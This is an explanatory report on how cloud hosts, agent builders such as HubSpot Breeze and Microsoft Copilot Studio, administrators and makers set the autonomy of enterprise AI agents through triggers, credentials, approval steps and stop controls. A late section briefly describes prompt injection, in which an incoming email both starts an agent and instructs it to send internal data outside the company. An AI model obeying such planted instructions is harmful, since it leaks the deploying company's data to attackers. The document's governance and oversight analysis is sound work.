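# Cloud platforms and enterprise agent builders: who sets the autonomy of AI agents at work

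## The layers between a model and an agent at work

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by sending an email or changing a customer record, and software that runs it in a loop until it finishes a task. Most companies that use agents reach the model through a cloud service or build the agent inside a business product, rather than dealing directly with the firm that trained the model. Those services and products contain the settings that determine whether an agent acts alone or waits for a person. Who controls these settings is disputed, partly because so many parties have some control over them.

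### From the developer to the user

The model developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model and writes its terms of use. Training shapes the model's behavior, including how readily it calls a tool and when it stops to ask a question. A cloud host runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it, along with access controls and logs. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI all host other companies' models.

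An agent builder is a product that a business uses to assemble an agent from a model, written instructions, tools and triggers, often without code. Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce and ServiceNow are examples. The builder usually supplies the harness. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a harness as the software that provides the control loop, runs the tools and manages the turns, so that a model can keep acting without a person stepping in.

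The other layers are within the deploying company, the business that uses the agent and is responsible for what it does. An IT administrator decides what everyone in the company may build. A maker builds a particular agent and may work in customer service or finance, with no technical or security role. The user asks the agent for something or reads afterwards what it did. One company or person can fill more than one layer. Google both trains and hosts models, and in a small firm the administrator may also be the maker.

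### Autonomy is separate from capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. This definition does not depend on how capable the model is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run alone on a narrow task. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but works through sums all day unsupervised has high autonomy and little agency.

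The scale has five levels, named for the role left to the user.

- **L1, operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator:** user and agent plan and work side by side, and the user can take over at any point.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
- **L4, approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs a sign-off.
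- **L5, observer:** the user can read the activity log and pull an emergency switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues illustrate that an agent's level of autonomy isn't determined by its capability by describing one imaginary agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. They did not measure anything. They call the level a choice for "developers", by which they mean whoever builds the agent. In a company that uses an agent builder, that person is often a maker who works there rather than at the firm that trained the model.

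The same autonomy label can mean different things on different scales. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) uses a scale from L0 to L4, on which an L2 agent prepares an action and a human approves its submission. That is closer to L4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers at ExxonMobil can rate capability and permission separately. They first rate what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and this rating caps what the company may allow. They then choose an allowed level, from A1, where a person calls the agent for one bounded task, to A5, where the agent acts within set policies and nobody supervises the steps. If the risk is unacceptable at one level, they consider a lower one. If it is unacceptable even at A1, they send the system back for redesign.

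Two working systems show how the ratings can differ. One repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It can pursue the whole goal of finding and fixing a gap (C4), but the company runs it under supervision (A3) because an unchecked repair can corrupt data that other systems rely on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3) but may only advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues describe their own employer's systems and do not measure whether the lower levels prevented any errors. Their cases show that a company can restrict an agent to less than it is capable of, and that one large company does so deliberately.

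### Six settings and a refund

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken. An agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and issues a refund. Six settings determine how much of this happens without a person involved.

What starts the agent? An employee can open the complaint and ask for help, or the arrival of the email can start the agent by itself, which makes the email an event trigger. The next setting is the agent's tools, and any limits on them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, happens to use a refund tool as its example: only a user named John may process refunds, and only up to $500. (The sample rule actually permits amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail.)

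An agent can use the credentials of the employee who made the request, those of its maker, or its own. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that when an agent uses a person's credentials, its actions look the same in the logs as that person's. If the agent pays the wrong customer, the logs will name an employee who may never have seen the complaint.

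The approval setting determines which actions wait for a person's approval: every refund, refunds above some amount, or none. Without a limit on running time, an agent that cannot find the order may keep trying all night. The last control is the power to stop the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu build controls for agents at Aurite AI. Their system checks a stop switch before authorising each action, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action, without waiting for a credential to expire.

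The same model, with the same two tools, can sit at either end of this table:

| Setting | Collaborator (L2) | Observer (L5) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An employee opens the complaint and asks | The customer's email arrives |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds | Order lookup, refunds |
| Credentials | The employee's | An account of the agent's own |
| Approval | Every refund | None |
| Running time | One complaint, with the employee working alongside | The whole inbox, day and night |
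| Who can stop it | The employee, at any step | An administrator, with an off switch |

Changing one row can change an agent's level. If refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, the agent in the right-hand column moves from L5 to L4. Capping its refund tool at $20 leaves it at L5, because the cap limits the agent's agency without changing its autonomy, though its mistakes will cost much less. For the L2 agent in the left-hand column, Feng and colleagues require a shared view of progress and a way to hand control back and forth. No switch can create these, so somebody must first build a screen where the employee can see the work and take it over.

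An approval step also doesn't guarantee careful review. An employee who faces hundreds of small refunds may approve them without reading, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave open. The autonomy level describes the agent's design and doesn't measure how closely people check its requests.

### Four meanings of "decide"

People who argue about who decides an agent's autonomy often mean different things by "decides". For example, an agent builder may *offer* an approval step for refunds, meaning that the product includes one. Someone must also *preset* the step by setting whether it is on or off by default. An administrator may *lock* it on so that no maker in the company can switch it off. A maker may *choose* its value for one agent, such as requiring approval for refunds above $100.

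Because customers choose the settings and the platform presets them, a platform company can truthfully say that its customers decide, and a critic can truthfully say that the platform does. The four powers also differ in strength. A maker cannot choose an approval step that the product does not offer, or remove one that an administrator has locked. A preset only makes an outcome more likely, and anyone with permission can change it.

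Limits on an agent also vary in strength. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, concludes that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. The researchers inspected the code and prompts of open-source projects without running them, so their evidence is about design rather than observed behaviour, but the point also applies to the refund agent. A written instruction never to refund more than $100 without asking depends on the model following it, and a persuasive customer might talk the model out of it. A rule in the refund tool's code rejects the payment whatever the model decides. A model developer's terms of use are weaker than either, since they forbid a configuration without preventing it.

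### How far defaults steer people

If most people leave settings as they find them, whoever chooses the defaults has much of the power over those settings. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants to compare opt-in and opt-out choices. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points when the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely. Ten datasets showed no statistically significant effect, and in two, preselecting an option significantly reduced its uptake.

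The average may also overstate the effect of defaults. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a different and broader collection of studies. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimated effect for the group of interventions that includes defaults fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and it was unclear whether any average effect remained. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection for such bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Their average of 27 points is a fair summary of the studies they collected, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of any particular switch.

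Defaults may influence administrators less than ordinary consumers, because reviewing settings is part of an administrator's job. Jachimowicz and colleagues expect defaults to have less influence on people with strong preferences. Experience may also weaken the effect. Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, tested 240 people registering for a conference of environmental economists, who could pay to offset the carbon emissions of their flights. Of those whose form preselected payment, 43.2% paid, compared with 39.3% of those whose form preselected no payment. The difference was not statistically significant, but with roughly 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

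Evidence from IT departments suggests the opposite. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) examined the settings of a commercial storage system, a web server and a database, whose users are mostly system administrators. Depending on the software, only 6.1% to 16.7% of the parameters had been set by a majority of users. Leaving the rest alone may often be sensible, since many of the parameters are obscure. But in 17.5% to 53.3% of the 620 real-world configuration problems the paper also studied, someone had kept a default that did not suit the system.

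The nearest parallel to an autonomy setting is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, in Microsoft's sign-in service for businesses. Microsoft (2023) reports that only 0.7% of the service's monthly users had it in 2017, and that making it free raised the share to 1.8%. In 2019 Microsoft switched it on by default for new customers. More than 80% of them left it on, although administrators had worried that the extra step would annoy their users. Overall use passed 25%, helped by the pandemic's changes to working life. These are the company's own figures, and there was no control group.

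An approval step is a similar nuisance, so its default setting probably influences administrators too, especially in firms that have little time for settings. But a company may buy an agent precisely so that nobody has to approve the refunds it issues, which gives the company a reason to look for the setting that turns approval off. It has no such reason with a sign-in service, which nobody buys to skip the second proof of identity.

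### Whose decision it is

One view is that when the shop's agent refunds a customer without anyone looking at the complaint, the platforms and the company's IT staff have decided to allow it. Oswal and Cadeddu argue more generally that alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend, belongs to the model, while authority belongs to the deployment, so even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits that someone else sets. They have a product to build on this argument, but ExxonMobil's practice is consistent with it. A stronger version of the argument gives the deploying company the final say, and the European Union's AI Act is relevant to that claim.

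The opposing answer is that model developers decide, through training, terms and the design of the interface that other software uses to call the model. Training matters most in situations the settings don't cover. Feng and colleagues note that an L4 agent must recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the agent's maker has not listed those actions, the model has to judge, and its judgement comes largely from its developer. For example, a model that stops to ask about an odd-looking refund lowers its own autonomy even though no one has changed a setting.

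A third view, which Anthropic has taken, is that the layers jointly determine autonomy. This fits how the settings are divided among the parties, but it can also become a way of holding nobody responsible. The view is definite only when those who hold it identify, for each setting, who offers it, who presets it, who can lock it and who chooses its value.

A developer's promises about autonomy limit an agent only to the extent that the developer makes the decisions that set the agent's autonomy. Suppose a developer commits to caution and trains its model to check with a person before doing anything irreversible. A shop then uses that model in an agent that an incoming email can start at two in the morning. The agent's refund tool needs no approval, and any question the model asks goes into a log that nobody reads until Monday.

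## Thirty agents compared: what enterprise platforms leave to the customer

Many business products let a company build an agent like the shop's, which an email can start while nobody is watching. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of these and other agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They selected 30 of 95 candidate products: 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a browser, computer or phone, and 13 enterprise platforms. Each product had to be open to the public, usable without software engineering and suited to general tasks. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer.

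For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields, ranging from price to approval steps and safety tests. They read public documents and tried demos where they could, but they did not test how any agent behaves. They sent each company a draft of its entries and allowed four weeks for corrections, but only four developers replied with substantive comments.

The results describe the market on 31 December 2025. The team corrects errors as people report them, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, but in late August 2026 the index's website still carried the 2025 edition with the same 30 agents. Some platforms have changed their settings since December 2025, and HubSpot, discussed below, may be one of them.

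### Design and deployment

On an enterprise platform, people make most of their decisions before the agent starts work. A maker sets the triggers, the actions and the guardrails, which are checks that block or flag unwanted behaviour. On 8 of the 13 platforms, an AI helper assists with this design at L1 or L2, meaning the maker directs it or works alongside it. The finished agent often runs at L3 to L5. A new email or a changed database record can start it, and no person takes part while it works.

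Staufer and colleagues name six products with this split: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. For example, the AI Agent Index's *watsonx Orchestrate* entry puts the designer's work at L1 and the finished agents at L4 to L5.

The design rating describes how a maker works with the helper to build an agent, while the deployment rating describes how the finished agent works with its users, who are often different people. A maker may spend a week carefully building and testing a refund agent, but when a complaint arrives a month later, there may be no one watching the agent, which will do whatever the maker's settings allow.

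For products on which customers build their own agents, the researchers rated the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, so these levels are closer to a ceiling than an average. The range from L3 to L5 is also wide. An L3 agent regularly consults its user, so a run with no human involvement belongs at L5, or at L4 if nothing comes up that needs a sign-off.

The list of six is probably too short, since it omits Zapier's and HubSpot's agents. Zapier's agents also run in the background once a maker has configured them, and the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry places them at L3 to L4 because they contact the user when something is unclear or goes wrong. HubSpot's agents can reach L5.

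### What the customer has to add

Several consumer agents come with restrictions on their tools or defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. Agent builders such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI AgentKit generally supply guardrails as optional modules, which have no effect until a maker adds them, and publish little about any built-in protection. Seven of the 13 enterprise products have documented guardrail options but no documented sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage a faulty agent can do.

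Enterprise platforms also generally leave it to the deploying company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Across all 30 products, the researchers found no documented default for 21. If the shop's agent writes to the customer about the broken kettle, the shop has to make sure the customer knows an AI wrote the message.

Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop an agent, but Staufer and colleagues found none for four products that can act autonomously. Three of those four are enterprise platforms: HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, customers can only stop every agent or withdraw the agent from service. A shop that notices one refund going wrong would then have to interrupt all the others to stop it.

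Customers also have little public information with which to judge how much protection they need to add. The Index has eight safety fields for each product, covering guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal tests, outside tests, benchmark results, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. The researchers found nothing public for most of the enterprise fields:

| Type of product | Safety fields with no public information | Share |
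|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat assistants | 42 of 96 | 44% |

An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, since a company may run tests it never publishes. A blank under known incidents may mean there were none to report. The enterprise group on the AI Agent Index website also includes Browser Use, which the paper discusses as a browser agent. Without it, the enterprise share would be between 64% and 72%, so the classification makes little difference.

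Enterprise platforms mostly publish information about compliance and data security. A SOC 2 certificate, for example, covers how a company protects customers' data, so the shop can learn little from it about whether its agent will refund the wrong person. Only four products in the Index have safety reports specific to the agent rather than the underlying model. These products come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none is an enterprise platform.

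### HubSpot Breeze and its review switch

HubSpot sells software for managing customer records, marketing and sales. Its Breeze agents are the enterprise case that Staufer and colleagues examine most closely. The person building an agent fills in the fields of a ready-made prompt instead of writing code, and HubSpot automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. The researchers rate Breeze's autonomy at L1 to L3 during design and at L5 when an event, such as a change in the data, starts the finished agent.

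They report that Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it in background workflows. According to HubSpot's help page *Use tools in Breeze studio*, dated March 2026, tools that change records or publish content ask for permission by default. Anyone who can edit the agent can turn this off for individual tools with a switch labelled "Review before running this tool".

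An event trigger doesn't necessarily bypass that switch. HubSpot's *Use assistants and agents in Breeze studio*, dated April 2026, states that workflows need approval to update customer records while the switch is on. For those updates, at least, an unattended run requires someone to set a trigger and someone to turn off the review. HubSpot may have tightened the product after the Index's cut-off date, or the researchers may have been describing agents whose makers had already turned the review off, but the documents don't show which.

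HubSpot therefore requires approval by default, but makers have a reason to remove it when a trigger starts the agent. If the review stays on, an update from an agent that starts at two in the morning has to wait until someone arrives to approve it. The company's administrators can limit who makes this decision. According to HubSpot, only top-level administrators, called Super Admins, can edit agents by default, while every user can run them. A company can also let every user edit agents, which allows many more people to turn off the review.

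HubSpot has since introduced a newer builder in public beta. HubSpot's *Meet Agent Hub and Agent Builder* lists scheduled times, contact updates and signals from other companies' software among the possible triggers for an agent. Custom agents can only read information until someone turns on write access, according to HubSpot's *Run agents and review output*, dated September 2026. If the maker never changes that setting, the agent cannot change customer records at all, which is a stronger limit than an approval step.

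According to the same page, an automated run uses the permissions of the agent's owner. An agent owned by a Super Admin could therefore have far wider access than one owned by a junior salesperson, even if their instructions are identical.

HubSpot also limits how much an agent can run, though mainly by volume and cost. Its *Run agents using workflows* gives a limit of 500 runs a day for the workflow step that starts an agent, and *Create and customize agents in the agent builder* explains that makers can limit the credits an agent spends. These limits cap the damage a badly configured agent can do, but 500 wrong updates in a day would still be a serious problem for most businesses.

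### Who can see what

Staufer and colleagues conclude from the Breeze case that the platform and the customer jointly make the deployed agent, and that neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way a customer will use an agent. The customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves and, in Breeze, does not choose the model. The researchers think this mutual ignorance can lead to more robust designs, presumably because each side has to guard against what it can't see, but they warn that it can also leave no single party clearly responsible.

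The argument is more convincing about the circumstances in which an agent works than about its settings. HubSpot runs Breeze on its own service, so it presumably stores every review setting and could count how many customers turn review off. Knowing what a changed record means inside a particular business would be much harder, such as whether a new value in one field causes another system to send a payment. The researchers suggest that licensing terms may restrict what HubSpot can see of its customers' deployments. If so, part of the problem is contractual, and HubSpot and its customers could agree to share more.

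A shop that uses HubSpot's agent can test it on a hundred old complaints, but HubSpot's published documents don't show how the agent performed in safety tests. HubSpot reports that an outside firm did penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but it hasn't published the method or results.

### Three model families under most of the products

Model developers have a different kind of influence, because almost all of the 30 products rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only the leading developers and Chinese companies run their own models. If one developer changed how readily its models pause for confirmation, the change could affect many products.

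Staufer and colleagues mostly treat this concentration as a weakness. A price rise, an outage or a decline in one model's safety could affect many products at once. They also see a benefit for people who test AI systems, who can focus on a handful of models. But they caution that testing the model alone is not enough, because an agent's risks depend on its tools and on how much autonomy the deploying company gives it.

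Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let customers select models from different providers, so a company that finds one model too hesitant can try another. This weakens each developer's influence over a customer, but it does less to weaken the combined influence of all three developers, especially if they train their models to behave similarly.

OpenAI leaves much more to the customer in AgentKit, its agent builder for businesses, than in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. ChatGPT Agent works at L2 to L4 and requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. OpenAI has published a safety report on it. AgentKit's guardrails are optional modules, and its agents can run with nobody involved after an event starts them. The comparison is rough, because the products do different jobs and the AgentKit rating describes the most capable agent a customer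 could build. Still, the difference is hard to explain by who trained the model, since OpenAI develops both products.

OpenAI and Google are model developers, but each also makes one of the six products that the researchers list, which complicates any contest between platforms and model developers. When a company uses Google's models in Gemini Enterprise, Google influences the agent both by training the models and by choosing which settings to offer.

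### Possible settings and actual ones

Public documents can show that customers are able to build an unattended agent, but not how many do. Breeze would be rated L5 whether every customer had turned off the review or only one had. The documents also don't show how often makers use event triggers, which guardrails they add, or whether the people who approve actions read them first.

The researchers also excluded agents that companies build for internal use only and those made for a single field such as law. They considered Amazon Bedrock Agents but did not include it among the 30. A company that writes its own agent on a cloud host may choose very different settings from one that fills in a HubSpot template, and it may have more technical staff to review them.

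HubSpot could partly show how much autonomy its customers give their agents by publishing the share of agents that have an event trigger and run with the review switched off. That share would be better evidence of autonomy in practice than the default setting, particularly if HubSpot also counted how many of those agents can change customer records.

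## Microsoft Copilot Studio: triggers, credentials and administrator blocks

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's agent builder for employees who may never have written code, while Microsoft Foundry is for developers. Like HubSpot's Breeze, Copilot Studio lets an employee set up an agent that runs with nobody present. The employee has to complete several steps first, and an administrator can block some of them.

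In *Agents that are persistent*, Moore (2026), a vice president responsible for Copilot Studio, imagines one such employee, an HR specialist who knows nothing about workflows or how agents work. The specialist describes how the company brings in new staff, and Microsoft's software helps turn that description and the company's existing policies into a working process. The feature is in an early-access programme, so most makers may not yet work this way.

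### How an agent comes to run alone

Event triggers work only with generative orchestration, a mode in which a model decides what the agent does next. In the older, classic mode, an agent follows conversation paths that the maker wrote in advance and tied to particular phrases. Makers can choose either mode in the classic version of the product, according to Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience*.

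The maker then picks a trigger from a library. Examples in Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* include a new file in a shared folder, a completed task in a planning app, and the passing of a set amount of time. When the event happens, the trigger sends the agent a message called the payload, which contains details of the event and sometimes instructions. The default instruction can be very short, such as "Use content from Body" for a changed database row. The maker can add more specific directions, but Microsoft warns that the agent may behave unexpectedly if these conflict with its general instructions.

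The model reads the payload and the general instructions, then chooses among the actions the maker has given the agent. It cannot create new ones. Microsoft recommends fewer than 15 actions in a row, because longer sequences can be unreliable.

How much this restricts the agent depends on the actions. Microsoft's *New and improved* describes a second harness, now generally available, that lets an agent plan its own steps and change the plan as it works. Agents on this harness can also operate a Windows computer in the cloud, including its browser and desktop programs. A maker who adds that tool still defines what the agent may use, but the model can do far more with a whole computer than with a tool that only looks up orders.

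Once published, an agent runs unattended and reacts every time its trigger event occurs. Before then, the maker has to start each test by hand. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* tells makers to cause the event once, select the payload it produced and watch how the agent reacts. The maker sees a warning about credentials before publishing, but the steps for adding a trigger don't include a sign-off from a second person. Some publishing routes do send an agent to an administrator for approval, according to Microsoft's guide to managing agents.

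The model's developer has some influence over how the agent chooses its actions, though makers can switch models, as on most enterprise platforms. Copilot Studio offers Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat, among others. Microsoft says an agent can't continue a session without the information it needs, so if a model trained to be cautious asks a question during an unattended run, the work may end there. This gives makers a reason to write instructions that discourage questions.

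### Whose credentials the agent uses

An agent usually has to sign in to another system before it can look up an order or change a record. According to Microsoft's overview, an event trigger can use only the maker's credentials, meaning the account the maker used to authorise the connection. For the agent to run on its own, every action that requires a sign-in must also use the maker's credentials. Otherwise the agent sends a message asking the user to sign in, and the work stops if nobody responds.

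The rule gives an unattended agent the same access as its maker. People who chat with the agent may be able to see data or cause actions that only the maker's account permits. The agent can also move information to places where more people can read it, for example by copying incoming emails into a database. Microsoft advises makers to test what their triggers pass on and to limit which events start the agent.

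Microsoft has begun to relax the rule. In a notice reposted by the IT firm itelio, it announced that triggers using the end user's credentials would enter public preview on 30 July 2026. A maker can share an agent that has such a trigger with colleagues, and the agent then works in the background on each colleague's behalf. Microsoft had planned to release these triggers in June 2025, according to D365Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*.

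An agent can now also have its own account. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced these accounts in October 2026 for agents that belong to the organisation and remain when individual employees leave their jobs. According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, published in November 2026, such an agent has a profile in the company directory and a place in the organisation chart. It can also join Teams and Outlook, Microsoft's chat and email services.

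Giving an agent its own account can make it safer, because the company can grant it less access than its maker has. It also removes an obstacle to unattended work, since the agent no longer needs to use a person's sign-in.

### Blocking the maker's credentials

Administrators can block makers from using their own credentials to authenticate an agent's tools. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) dates the control's preview to September 2025 and its general release to August 2026. The block is off by default, according to another Microsoft notice that itelio reposted, so makers can use either their own credentials or the end user's until an administrator turns it on.

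Microsoft presents the block mainly as a way to stop people from gaining the maker's access through an agent, but it also greatly reduces agents' autonomy. Microsoft warns that once the block is on, each tool call needs a live user to sign in, and agents that start on a schedule or an event fail. The block applies to existing agents as well as new ones and may take only about a minute to take effect. An administrator who wanted only to protect some customer data could shut down every overnight agent in that part of the company.

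The credential block therefore also stops agents built under the older rule from running unattended. It may not stop the newer kinds. Microsoft says triggers with end-user credentials can run fully in the background, but according to its guide to the block, every trigger requires an active user. The guide may predate the preview, or the block may disable these triggers too. The guide also covers only makers' and end users' credentials, so it is unclear how the block treats an agent with its own account.

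A more direct way for a company to prevent unattended runs is to block event triggers. Microsoft's *Data policy example* explains how an administrator can do this for selected environments, the separate workspaces in which makers build agents. A maker who then tries to add a trigger sees an error and a suggestion to contact an administrator. Microsoft says in one place that the policy stops makers from adding triggers and in another that it stops the use of triggers, so an administrator would need to check whether agents that already have a trigger keep running.

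### What administrators can lock

Administrators can restrict Copilot Studio agents in many other ways, but most of these restrictions control what an agent can access or who can use it rather than whether it runs autonomously.

| What an administrator can restrict | Available restriction | Documented default |
|---|---|---|
| Event triggers | Block them in chosen environments | Makers can add them |
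| Credentials for tools | Allow the maker's, the end user's or both | Both |
| Connectors, which link agents to other systems | Allow only approved connectors and actions | An approved-only policy blocks everything not on its list; no default given for environments without one |
| Sharing of Copilot Studio agents | Limit how widely makers can share, including the number of people | Unspecified |
| Sign-in by the agent's users | Require a Microsoft sign-in or block anonymous access | Sign-in is on, but a maker can turn it off unless an administrator prevents it |
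| Types of agent that users can install | Allow or exclude agents from Microsoft, the company itself or outside publishers | Unspecified |
| Employees who can use agents | Everyone, nobody or chosen groups | Everyone |

The two restrictions that most directly affect autonomy, those on triggers and on maker credentials, are off until an administrator turns them on. If administrators tend to keep defaults, as the research on system settings suggests, most makers who want an unattended agent will be able to build one. Connector policies can still make such an agent much less dangerous. Microsoft points out that an agent can act only through what its environment allows, so a short list of approved connectors limits the agent even if its account later gains wider permissions.

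The Microsoft 365 admin center, the main console for a company's Microsoft services, has an agent sharing page that is easy to misread. According to Microsoft, the page applies only to agents made with Agent Builder, a separate tool in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Choosing "No users" there does not restrict the sharing of Copilot Studio agents, which administrators limit in a different console. Even with that setting, employees can still share Agent Builder agents with specific individuals.

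Sign-in also has two controls, but the stricter one applies. If an administrator blocks anonymous access in either place, anonymous users can't use the agent, according to a notice on itelio's website.

In a large company, the administrator's role is also split among several people. Microsoft describes one administrator who runs the environments and approves connectors, another who manages agents' identities and access, and a compliance and data security team that protects the information. For the credential block, settings for a group of environments override those of each environment in it. The administrator of a single department's environment may therefore have little to decide, and the person who can lock a setting for the whole group may know nothing about an agent it affects.

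### Approval before a tool runs

In *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a product roadmap entry, Microsoft also announced a switch that makers set for each tool in each agent. When the model calls a tool with the switch on, the agent pauses and shows a person the planned action. The person can approve the call, approve for the rest of the session, or refuse. Microsoft's examples of suitable tools include those that send emails, close support tickets and process payments.

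The software enforces the pause regardless of the agent's instructions. Microsoft does not state the switch's default setting, but its description of makers "requiring" approval suggests that the switch is off until a maker turns it on. The entry does not mention a way for administrators to lock the switch on, so, as announced, the decision appears to be entirely the maker's.

It is also uncertain whether the switch was released on time. The entry, published on 1 September 2026, describes what Copilot Studio "now" lets makers do, but lists the feature as in development and due for general release that month. A planned date on a Microsoft roadmap is weak evidence of a release, since triggers with end-user credentials were delayed by a year.

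Makers already had other ways to involve a person. In November 2025 Microsoft described a preview feature that lets an agent ask a named person for information or explicit approval, for instance to confirm a purchase order. Onuorah's *Build advanced approvals in agent flows* introduced a preview of more elaborate approvals within agent flows, which are automated sequences of steps. Both require more design work than a switch. The agent can't easily pay before getting approval if the maker puts both steps into one fixed sequence, but the order may depend on the model if the maker supplies them as separate tools.

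In some flows, the approver may be another model. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* describes a stage in which a model compares a request with the company's rules, then approves or rejects it and gives a reason. According to a notice on itelio's site, makers would decide whether a person could veto the result, and Microsoft postponed the general release planned for October 2025. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, such a stage wouldn't lower an agent's autonomy to L4, because no user takes part in the approval. A manager who sees "Approved" in a record would need to know whether a person or a model approved the request.

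Microsoft says that another of its products, Microsoft 365 Copilot, asks the user by default before an agent sends data to a plugin, an add-on that connects the agent to an outside service. Users can normally choose "always allow" for requests that only fetch data, but not for those that create, change or delete it. This default is less of a burden than HubSpot's review of unattended runs, because the user is already in the conversation.

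### The help-desk agent nobody reviewed

In February 2026 Microsoft published a list of ten common mistakes in configuring agents, which it said it had observed in real organisations. They include sharing an agent with the entire company and leaving an agent running after its owner has left. The list also includes letting agents use their maker's credentials, although the older rule required this for an agent to run alone.

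Microsoft illustrates the list with a help-desk agent. Someone on the support team builds it with simple instructions and connects it to a company database through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link agents to outside tools and data. They decide that users needn't sign in, because the agent is only for internal use and the data belongs to employees. The security team gets no alert and doesn't review the agent. By Microsoft's count, the agent has more than half of the ten problems.

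The example supports the view that makers often take important decisions without security staff knowing. Microsoft writes that readers might be surprised how often such agents exist, and it is well placed to know, since it runs the platform and sells security software that inspects it. But it gives no frequencies for any of the ten mistakes, and the article promotes that software's search tools as the way to find them, so the list is good evidence that the mistakes occur but not of how common they are.

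The help-desk agent also waits for someone to ask it a question, so it isn't evidence that makers are quietly removing people from the process. Another of the ten risks is closer to that problem, because an agent with generative orchestration can choose an email's recipient and content while it runs. A prompt injection could therefore make it send internal data outside the company. If incoming email triggers the agent, an attacker can start it and give it instructions in the same message.

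Microsoft gives two different accounts of which credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. It says makers may use their own credentials because this is the default for certain tools, but it also says that the default for tools is the end user's credentials and that a maker who changes this sees a warning. Both statements could be true if some tools are exceptions, but Microsoft doesn't identify them. A maker who kept the default setting for one of these exceptions would give the agent the maker's own access, while for any other tool the maker would have to choose to do so.

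Microsoft's November 2026 guide to governing agents cites a company report in which 29% of employees had used unsanctioned AI agents for work. The figure doesn't cover mistakes like that of the help-desk maker, who used an approved product but chose bad settings.

### What Agent 365 shows

Microsoft launched Agent 365 in May 2026 to make such agents visible. It lists a company's agents in one registry, including drafts from Copilot Studio, and flags those that have no owner, have a serious security risk or are waiting for an administrator's approval. A company needs the right licence to use it. Many staff can see the overview, but only people with one of two senior administrator roles can approve an agent or assign it an owner.

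At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. It also announced a preview of a continuously updated risk rating for each agent, which administrators can see in several of Microsoft's security products. Microsoft is giving agents from other companies' platforms, including Salesforce, Amazon and Google, identities in Entra, its identity service, so that a customer's IT staff can apply access rules to them and revoke their access. It expected to finish extending these identities to the supported platforms in December. Copilot Studio has automatically created an Entra identity for every new agent since July.

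These changes give administrators much more power over agents they know about. If Agent 365 works as Microsoft describes, an administrator could find the help-desk agent in the registry, see its owner and restrict it without contacting the maker. The company still has to assign someone to check the agent, and that person has to be able to judge whether its settings suit the work.

The total of 50 million is a poor measure of autonomy, because it counts an agent that answers questions about holiday leave the same as one that issues payments overnight. The standard overview in the admin center doesn't separate them either. It counts active users, defined as people who sent an agent a prompt and received a reply, so an agent that starts only on events would have none. It also reports total working hours, but measures them from the start of a user's request. None of its figures counts the agents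 that have an event trigger and no approval step.

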